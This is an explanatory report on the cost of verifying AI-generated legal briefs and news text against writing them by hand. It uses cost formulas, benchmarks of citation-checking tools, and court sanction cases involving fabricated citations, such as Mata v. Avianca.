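# When verifying AI output costs more than producing it by hand

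## What it costs to write, to generate and to check

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, can draft a legal brief, a news item or a research memo in seconds. The drafts usually read well, but some contain errors, such as an invented court decision, a made-up quotation or a figure from the wrong year. Whoever signs or publishes the text is still responsible for it, so someone has to check it. In this report, generation means producing the draft, and verification, or checking, means finding out by any method whether it is correct. AI has made generation much faster without speeding up checking to the same degree, and for some jobs the checking may take longer than doing the whole job by hand. Law and journalism are good places to look for such jobs, because people in both fields checked facts and references long before AI and can compare.

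### Why a fluent draft can be false

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that this training pushes a model towards falsehoods even when every sentence in the text is true. The model learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out if the date is missing from the training text. A sentence that begins "she was born on" still needs a date, so the model supplies one. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after this first stage is at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.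 It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

Later training reduces the problem, but the usual tests encourage guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

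A model can reproduce the format of a case citation perfectly because the format is completely regular, but the names and page numbers are arbitrary and may appear in only a few documents. This leads to fabricated citations (also called hallucinations), which are references, quotations or facts that a model made up and presented as real. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found no consistent fall in the rate of invented legal citations from older to newer models.

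### What a citation is for, and what an editor checks

Lawyers and judges argue from authority, mostly statutes and earlier decisions, and a citation lets the reader look the authority up. In *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, Martin (2013) says a citation should identify the document and the relevant part of it, let the reader find it, and help the reader decide whether it is worth finding. His example is "Cmty. for Creative Nonviolence v. Reid, 490 U.S. 730 (1989)", which tells a lawyer the parties, the volume and page, and that the US Supreme Court decided the case in 1989. Martin expects readers to choose which citations to follow up, so ordinarily nobody checks them all. Claremont Colleges Library's guide for students adds that citations show the analysis rests on careful research, an impression that an invented citation also gives.

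Journalists check a wider range of things. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* lists "everything", including the spelling of names, dates, ages, quotations, numbers, unit conversions and whether the individual facts add up to a fair picture. Rolzhausen (2023) described the process at The Atlantic in *Word by Word, Line by Line*. The author first annotates the draft with sources or walks the checker through it. The checker then underlines every fact in red pencil, interviews the author's sources, consults outside experts and raises each problem with the author. Checking a very short article takes a few hours, while checking a long and legally risky one takes weeks or months. In *How to work with fact checkers*, Cross (2025) tells writers to expect requests for recordings, transcripts and documents.

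Few newsrooms can afford this. Mariam Elba, who once led the fact-checking desk at The Intercept, writes in a guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that full-time checkers are now rare and that reporters more often check their own stories. Carol Robidoux, who founded the local news site Manchester Ink Link, told the Concord Monitor that she tends to check everything from names to figures, but checks new reporters' work more thoroughly than that of a reporter who has covered the same beat for years.

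In both trades, a check can mean several things. An existence check confirms that the cited case, article or quotation exists. A support check means reading the source to see whether it says what the text claims. A completeness check looks for anything important that the text leaves out.

### Checking as a by-product of writing

A lawyer writing a brief by hand searches for a case, opens it, reads enough to see that it helps, and cites it. By then she knows that the case exists and roughly what it decided. Her time sheet has no entry for verification, because she checked the case in the same reading that found it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) makes a similar assumption in its mathematical model of a worker who chooses between doing a task and delegating it. Without AI, the only cost in the model is that of doing the task, and a separate checking cost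 appears only with delegation. The Atlantic's red pencils show that this is a simplification, but it is close for a writer working alone.

Someone checking an AI draft has to read the sources after the text is written, and she did not choose them. She would have dropped some of them after a paragraph. Others may not exist, and establishing that can take longer than reading a real case. A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice wrote in a comment under Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that established research methods lead to real cases, whereas someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may need quite a while to be sure it doesn't exist.

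Checking a draft also means reconstructing its argument. Ma (2026) describes this problem for scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*. An author has in mind a structure of claims, evidence and assumptions, but prose obscures it, so each reviewer has to rebuild it before testing it, repeating the previous reviewer's work. The same reasoning applies to AI drafts, except that possibly nobody ever had the structure in mind.

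How much checking a writer does while writing depends on how she works. Elba advises reporters to note the source of each statement as they draft, and warns that without organised records a story can be "nearly impossible" to check later. She adds that the errors fact-checkers meet most often come from journalists writing from memory. According to the Slaw article, many litigators do not read the cases they rely on, but copy citations from old templates and trust headnotes, the short summaries printed above a decision. The commenter had never seen this in his own practice, and neither he nor the article gives a count. If the article is even partly right, though, work by hand has its own error rate, which a fair comparison has to include.

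### The break-even condition

Using AI pays when

$$G + V + pR + aL < H + hL$$

with every cost in the same unit, say minutes of someone's working time:

- $G$ is generation: writing the prompt, supplying documents and waiting for the draft.
- $V$ is checking.
- $p$ is the chance that the draft needs repair, and $R$ is what the repair costs, anywhere from swapping one citation to redoing the job.
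- $H$ is the work by hand, including the reading that doubles as checking.
- $L$ is the loss from an error that gets published or filed.
- $a$ and $h$ are the chances that an error survives into the final text, with AI and by hand.

Other cost models use much the same parts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, counts prompting, waiting, checking, repair and undetected errors. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides human effort into specifying the task, splitting it into pieces, verifying and correcting. The first two are part of $G$ here.

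Moving everything except $V$ to the right gives

$$V < H - G - pR - (a - h)L$$

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the checking cost at which using AI costs as much as working by hand. $G$ is usually small, so it has little effect on the break-even point, and comparing checking costs with generation costs can therefore mislead. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of generating false news articles with AI and fact-checking them with an AI agent. For the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to check, a ratio above a hundred. That ratio is a problem for anyone facing large numbers of such articles, but a writer deciding whether to use AI needs to compare $V$ with $H$, which the ratio leaves out.

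$V$ and $a$ also depend on each other, since less checking lets more errors through. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, leaving two wrong figures in the brief. Lijo therefore divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right.

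Checking also has diminishing returns. In Lijo's model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking finds about 63% of errors and ten minutes finds about 86%. At some point it is rational to stop checking, and if errors are rare enough, it is rational not to start. If repairing an error takes ten minutes and missing one loses 600 minutes, checking isn't worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

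*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, considers an expert who tries the model, reviews the draft and does the job herself if the draft is not good enough. Lijo worked through the paper's numbers for GPT-5, a model from 2025. The average task took 404 minutes by hand. The model's draft took about 4.5 minutes to produce and 109 to review, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks by hand, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves 44 minutes per task, and redoing the work takes more time (246 minutes) than reviewing it. Later models' drafts need redoing less often, but if each review still takes 109 minutes, even instant and flawless drafts would make this workflow only 3.7 times as fast as working by hand. The calculation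 also makes the generous assumption that the review catches every error.

### An invented example

*Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an article on the legal research site LLRX, supposes that an AI does research that would take a lawyer ten hours by hand and returns 25 citations. The author guesses that checking them could take eight hours or more. Nobody timed this, and the figures that follow are also invented.

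Checking 25 citations takes 50 minutes at 2 minutes each, which is perhaps enough to confirm that each case exists. At 20 minutes each, enough to read the relevant part of a decision, it takes 8 hours 20 minutes. If writing by hand takes ten hours, the break-even is 24 minutes per citation, before generation and repair. Half an hour of prompting and a one-in-four chance of a two-hour repair lower it to 21.6 minutes. At 20 minutes per citation, the lawyer still saves 40 minutes. If using AI also raises the chance of an error in the filing by 2 percentage points, that saving is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of work.

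Suppose the lawyer working by hand would have read 25 cases for 20 minutes each. Reading would then take 8 hours 20 minutes of her ten hours, and the AI saves her only the remaining 1 hour 40 minutes of searching and writing, because she still has to read the cases to check the draft. On these assumptions, checking takes longer than doing the work by hand only when the checker has to do things the writer would not have done, such as chasing cases that do not exist, reading irrelevant ones or repairing an argument that fails. A longer draft has the same effect. Liang assumes that checking grows in proportion to the output unless a machine can do it, and an AI can supply 50 citations about as easily as 25. With 50 citations, the research question is the same, but the break-even point drops to 12 minutes of checking per citation.

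### Slow, too expensive, or not done

People who complain about checking AI output often conflate three claims: that checking is slow, that it costs more than doing the work by hand, and that people don't do it. The LLRX article makes all three. It says that verification costs more than AI saves, and later that the lawyers caught citing invented cases "simply didn't take the time to verify".

Checking is often slow, and it was slow at The Atlantic without any AI. But a high $V$ alone does not determine whether AI saves time, because doing the work by hand may take even longer, as it did in GDPval.

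To show that checking takes longer than doing the work by hand, someone has to time both on the same kind of job and to the same standard of accuracy. Yuvaraj (2025) makes a weaker claim in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, arguing that the duty to check often leaves lawyers with a negligible gain from AI. The generation-verification gap is the opposite idea, that judging an output is easier than producing it.

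When people don't check AI output, that is only weak evidence about what checking costs. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for example by asking several models, and most accounts did not mention checking at all. Some of those people may have checked without saying so, and others may have skipped it because it took too much time or money, or because the advice looked right. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a similar problem for software teams. It proposes a "Verification Tax", the cost of testing, review and rework divided by the cost of generation, and warns that a low figure may only mean that a team skipped its tests.

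The cost of checking can affect how much gets checked. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who has no data on where her AI tool tends to fail, so she must check everything or accept the risk. But a reviewer may also check less when the cost of checking hasn't changed. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts of which 30% contained a wrong figure, and set a fixed cost for each look-up. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 drafts and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer was a single AI model, so these numbers do not carry over to lawyers or editors. Look-ups cost the same in both conditions, and making them cheaper would not have corrected the reviewer's false belief about the error rate.

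## What checking a citation or a claim involves

A citation to an American court decision includes the parties, the volume and the first page, and it can also give the exact page that supports the writer's point. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", 997 is the volume, "F.2d" is the reporter (the series of law reports), 762 is the first page, and 767 is the exact page, called the pincite. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right, and a correct citation can still follow a sentence that the decision doesn't support.

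A thorough checker asks, roughly in order of increasing effort, whether the case exists, whether the name and number belong to the same case, whether the page is right, whether the quotation is exact, whether the decision supports the claim, and whether the draft leaves out anything that matters. The first two questions make up the existence check, and a database lookup can answer both. The next three make up the support check, which requires the text of the decision, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The last question is the completeness check, which may require reading decisions that the draft never mentions.

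### Looking up the case

To check that a case exists, a lawyer types its volume, reporter and page into a database such as Westlaw, which charges for access, or CourtListener, a free archive run by a nonprofit. If a case comes up, she compares its name with the name in the brief. She doesn't have to read the decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited "2019 WL 1396975" as Tinch v. Video Industrial Services. That number belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob, a New York case, so anyone who looks it up can see the mismatch at once.

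A lookup that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The same three Princeton researchers collected 27,949 distinct citations from pre-2022 federal appeal briefs. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten, mostly because they used the numbering of Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. A lawyer who gets no result has to try a paid database, or look for a court docket or another decision that mentions the case. AI checkers have the same difficulty. The researchers tested several on 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 by other routes and left 33 undecided.

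A search can also return a misleading hit. Judges often repeat an invented citation when they reprimand the person who filed it, so a search for the invented case may bring up a real decision. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both put warnings on such decisions. Westlaw adds its warning within a day or two of the decision entering the database, and until then a hurried checker could take the hit as confirmation.

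How often the lookup finds a fabrication depends heavily on the model. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight successive default models of free ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting prompts, reconstructed from real filings with fabricated citations. The researchers then looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 only 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from November 2025, 6.57%. These are low estimates, because the researchers counted a citation as fabricated only if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match, and so didn't count real cases cited for false claims.

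If errors are independent, a draft with 25 citations has an 82% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-5.1's rate, and a 27% chance at the lowest GPT-4o rate. Fabrications probably cluster in some drafts, which would lower both figures, but the lawyer still has to look up all 25 citations because they don't know which are false. Newer ChatGPT models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The median case from GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times in other decisions, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o models. Obscure cases may suit the argument better, but free databases are more likely to lack them.

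The strongest current models do far better on at least one kind of legal reference. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, includes a test in which models cite sections of statutes from memory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some smaller models did much worse. GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, which its developers had trained further on legal material, invented 11.1% of the sections it cited.

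At fabrication rates as low as the best of these, checking that a citation exists might no longer be worthwhile for its own sake. Suppose a lookup takes two minutes and always catches a fabrication. If 6.57% of citations are invented, the lookup is worthwhile when filing an invented one would do more harm than losing about 30 minutes of work. At one in 4,940, the harm would have to exceed about 165 hours of work. A sanction and an angry client could well do that much harm, so even then a careful lawyer might keep looking cases up. The low rate also may not carry over to court decisions, because a country has a limited stock of statutes with sections in numerical order, whereas case names and page numbers are arbitrary. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) note in *LegalCiteBench* that existing legal benchmarks largely test skills other than naming real cases from memory.

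### Page numbers and quotations

To check a pincite, the lawyer has to open the decision and find the cited page. The page numbers come from the printed reporter, and free copies of a decision often lack them. With such a copy, she can confirm that a passage is in the decision, but not that it is on page 767. A wrong page number seldom misleads anyone about the law, but it slows every later check because the reader has to search the whole decision for the passage.

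To check a quotation, the checker needs the text of the cited decision but not its page numbers. The checker searches the text for a few of the quoted words, then compares the rest, since a quotation may differ from the original by a single word. If the words aren't there, the quotation is wrong as cited, and the checker needs to look further only to learn where it came from. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, a 2025 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the petitioner attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an earlier decision. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that the decision was about an arrest warrant and didn't contain the sentence. She then searched other cases, in Delaware and elsewhere, and didn't find it there either.

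Some firms now require proof that someone opened each decision they quote. Langham (2026) describes a firm that adopted new rules after its lawyers filed an AI-written memorandum with false quotations and misdescribed cases. Lawyers there must now provide a PDF of the decision behind every quotation. The PDF makes a quotation quick to check, but it doesn't prove that anyone read the decision.

### A real case and a false claim

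To check whether a decision supports a claim, someone has to read and understand it. If the decision supports the claim, the checker can often stop at the supporting passage, which a correct pincite helps her find quickly. Otherwise, she may have to read the whole decision to be sure no such passage exists. One lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court had "emphasized" in Blackwell v. Eskin that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision is real but contains nothing to that effect, which a checker could not have established from any single line.

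A checker can reject a claim that a court decision contradicts on finding the contradiction, but has to read the entire decision to reject one that it neither supports nor contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) is a benchmark of 3,396 claims about court decisions. The decision supports a quarter of the claims and contradicts half, and the remaining quarter concern things it doesn't mention. Some of these add a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence or the name of the trial judge. Others assert that the court declined to address a common defence that never came up.

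The decision also has to be good law, meaning no court has since overturned or withdrawn it. *Who Checks the Citations?* gives a counterexample, Fletcher v. District of Columbia, which the court withdrew on rehearing. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and marks those that undermine it. CourtListener doesn't provide that information.

A Delaware lawyer's attempt to correct a brief illustrates how much harder it is to check that a source supports a claim than to check a quotation. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), a dispute over the advancement of legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later the other side reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer filed a corrected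 version the next day, but he had only deleted the quotation marks around the false statements of law and had not changed the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the other side objected again, he replied that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

Will, who also judged this case, examined one of them in her order of 1 July. The corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp. for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. Perconti is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and Will found that the principle does not appear in it. A text search can expose an invented quotation in seconds, but the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks, so there were no longer any exact words to search for and the only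 way to find the error was to read the decision.

The order required the lawyer to explain why he had kept the propositions and whether he had personally reviewed the decisions before filing the correction. On 13 November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, without verifying the authorities himself. Will didn't sanction the firm, which had a written review policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

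AI legal research tools search a database of real cases before drafting an answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe what the search finds. Some vendors advertised the technique as "hallucination-free". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested that claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. The tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general model of the time, but still hallucinated in at least one query out of six, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. If a lawyer asked for support for a mistaken proposition, a tool might also supply it instead of correcting her.

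Those products are at least two years old, and general models can now search. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of later studies, concludes that legal tools generally cite more reliably, mainly because of their curated databases and citators, but that general AI with web search can compete on some tasks. In one comparison, both scored higher than human lawyers, who got 69%. A search function helps only if the model uses it. In *NitiBench+*, whether a model searched determined how often it invented a statute section.

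### How much of this software can do

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI can check citations. Of its 1,300 short entries, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 entries are older language models' accounts of what particular cases decided. The researchers checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as accurate. Across the whole benchmark, 1,107 of 4,499 citations, about one in four, contain an error.

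*Who Checks the Citations?* tested GPT-5 with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. At each step, GPT-5 could look up a citation, search the web, open a decision or search inside one, and it kept a running list of what it had marked correct, false or undecided. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reports GPT-5's results. A revised version gives new figures for GPT-5 and adds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. The percentages are shares of the planted or known errors that each system caught.

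| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, revised | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Made-up reporter, random volume and page | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | Name or reference swapped with another real case | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Pincite moved to an earlier page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
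| Misrepresentation | Account of the decision changed, or already wrong in a model's answer | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases slightly overstates its ability, because the researchers used made-up reporters as well as made-up cases. For example, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" cites a series that has never existed. A citation fabricated by a chatbot usually names a real reporter, and its number may belong to another case. If it does, the error is a name mismatch, and GPT-5 caught nearly all of those too.

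The researchers attribute the 18.2% for wrong pages to GPT-5's lack of access to Westlaw and Lexis, the only sources of official page numbers for many decisions. The revised figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. About four-fifths of the decisions that the AI systems retrieved had both usable text and page numbers. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, caught 50.9% of wrong pages with the same tools as GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 18.9%. These percentages are based on few examples and have wide margins of error, about 16 points either way for GPT-5's 52.8%.

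False alarms limit how much work such a system saves, because a lawyer has to recheck citations that turn out to be correct. In the revised version, only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a real error, against 76.1% for Claude Code. For every hundred errors, GPT-5 catches about 84 and raises about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code catches about 63 and raises about 20. In a brief where fewer than one citation in four is wrong, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and Anthropic has released stronger models than Opus 4.8, so current systems may well catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

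Even for software, the support check takes most of the effort. GPT-5 spent 38.9% of its steps searching or reading decisions it had already found. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the test, spent less than a fifth of its steps that way and caught under half of the misrepresentations. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. In three of the categories, more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it hadn't finished checking when it reached the 30-step limit. It sometimes wasted steps repeating a search that had already failed. The median excerpt has only two citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected has over a thousand.

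GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One lawyer had cited Vela v. City of Houston as "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". Another had quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the source has "jurisdiction of all". These mistakes do much less harm than an invented rule of law.

### Paying to see the law

American court decisions are in the public domain, but reading them can still cost money. PACER, the federal courts' official system, charges by the page, and *Who Checks the Citations?* cites a law library's estimate that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query. At that price, looking up 25 citations separately could cost $2,500, as much as the sanction in Leiske. A large firm with a flat-rate subscription pays nothing extra for another lookup, so it can check the same citations for far less than an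 opponent who pays per query.

Lawyers who research by hand also pay for access to cases, so that expense raises $H$ as well as $V$ in the break-even condition. But people who represent themselves without a subscription might have filed a brief with few citations or none if they had written it by hand. With AI they can file one with 25, but they still can't open all the cases, so checking the draft may cost them more than producing it did, even though reading a decision takes no longer than before.

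The first step is much easier in Canada. CanLII, a free nonprofit database, covers courts in every Canadian jurisdiction, and one tribunal remarked that confirming a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues add that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so free citation-checking software can't use it. Even with free access, someone still has to read the decision.

### What the draft leaves out

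Each check so far starts from a name, number, quotation or claim on the page, but an omission gives the checker nothing to look up. LePhantomCite has no category for omissions, and adding one would require someone to establish which cases each brief should have cited.

Some omissions are from sources that the draft does cite. A brief may state a rule correctly but leave out the exception in the next paragraph. A checker who reads the whole decision will probably notice, but one who goes straight to the cited page may not, so a checker looking for omissions can't rely on a pincite to shorten the reading. Likewise, an editor who wants to know what an AI summary of a council meeting left out has to go back to the recording or the full transcript.

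A draft can also omit whole sources. American lawyers must tell the court about decisions from its own jurisdiction that go directly against their position, if the other side hasn't, so a brief with 25 genuine, accurately described cases can still be seriously deficient. To find a missing case, the lawyer has to search the same databases with much the same queries as if she were starting from nothing. A citator shortens the search when the missing case cites one already in the draft, but it doesn't help with a line of cases that the draft missed entirely.

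This is why completeness takes the longest to check. In the invented example of a ten-hour brief, AI saved the lawyer at most 1 hour 40 minutes of searching and writing. If she has to repeat the search, she saves only writing time, and she also has to read the cases in the draft that she would not have chosen herself. An hour of prompting and correcting the draft could easily use up the time she still saves.

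She could settle for a sample. Suppose she searches for an hour without looking at the draft and finds eight relevant decisions, six of which the draft also cites. That suggests the draft cites about three quarters of the decisions it should, though the true share is probably lower, because her search and the AI's both find prominent decisions more easily and so tend to miss the same cases. She now has two missing cases and reason to think there are more, but to find those she has to continue the research.

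## What the court record of fabricated citations shows

The best-known court case about invented citations is Mata v. Avianca, from 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its subscription to another service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT instead, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

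According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz then typed prompts such as "show me more cases" into ChatGPT, which made up cases in response. On 1 March he finished a filing that cited and quoted them. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the decisions it cited.

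Avianca's lawyers were the first to notice, telling the court two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. Castel's own search also failed, so he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca submitted excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into a claim by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Its volume and page number lead to a different case, J.D. v. Azar.

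On 25 May, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT, and in June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He held that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Rule 11 treats a signature on a filing as a promise that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others had questioned the cases. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

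Schwartz looked up Varghese, a case that didn't exist, and found nothing, but he explained the result away. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before the March filing or only before sending the court the excerpts. He had also confirmed two other cases in Fastcase. He told Castel he had supposed the missing case might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to get at. But the citation placed Varghese in the Federal Reporter, a printed series, so an opponent with a good database could expect to find it.

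### How a decision enters the database

Most counts of such cases come from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). American cases are easier to find because court information is more accessible in the United States.

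For a decision to qualify, the court or tribunal must discuss the use of AI more than in passing and find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call.

The early entries are mixed. In one, an Australian appeal court said only that a man had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. Another is based on a press report from Manchester, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether the court issued a formal decision. In a third, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), includes suspected as well as confirmed cases in its hundred, so its total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

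An error therefore becomes an entry only if the author misses it or lets it stand, an opponent or judge spots it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. If the parties settle first, or the judge ignores the bad citation, there is no entry.

### What the totals contain

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded 116 cases from 12 countries soon after the database appeared. Later totals come from Charlotin's page, from the legal data company Vaquill (2026), which downloaded the underlying file in October, and from Robert's interview with Charlotin in November.

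| Date | Decisions listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Of the 2,184 decisions in October, 1,492 came from the United States. Of the American decisions, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Decisions involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download.

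Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded for only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries, and some entries record only a warning, so these figures are not a count of punishments. The database is also a poor guide to which AI tools fabricate citations, because 466 of the 587 entries list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

It matters whether a lawyer made the error, because a lawyer could have written the brief by hand. The effort of checking an AI draft can then be compared with the effort of writing one. Many people without a lawyer could not have written the brief at all, or not in a reasonable time. Their errors show that unchecked AI text reaches the courts, but are weak evidence on whether checking takes more effort than a professional's own work.

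Charlotin also sorts the errors within each entry by type. For Mata he lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. A fabricated case can also misrepresent real ones. Castel named six real decisions that the fake Varghese opinion cited for things they don't contain. A Social Science Space analysis of incidents up to mid-December 2025 found that fabricated citations were the most common type, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. That order partly reflects how easy each type is to notice, since a simple lookup exposes only the invented cases.

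### Both sides in Withers

The record of a Mississippi dispute over legal fees shows in unusual detail who failed to check what. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the city of Aberdeen for unpaid fees. In late 2025 the two sides filed three documents that cited a total of six nonexistent cases, four in the city's filings and two in Withers's. Judge Sharion Aycock questioned all four lawyers at a hearing in January and described their answers in the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026).

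Kathryn Williams, the partner who wrote the city's filings, had used an AI research tool that her firm had bought about three months earlier. The firm's policy required its lawyers to verify the tool's output. She told Aycock that the tool was built for the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said that it was supposed to cover the region after all.

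On the other side, Kathleen Wilson had drafted with a program called First Drafts. She said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, and Aycock didn't believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She admitted to that court that she had not verified them either.

Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the filings. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of Wilson's drafts with her but never looked at the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and she did the same with these. Neither local lawyer knew that a colleague was using AI.

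Aycock removed all four from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred Williams and Wilson from her district for two years. None of the explanations she recorded was that checking would have taken too long. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lawyer facing sanctions would be reluctant to tell a judge that. But Williams skipped verification even though her firm had already decided it was worth the time.

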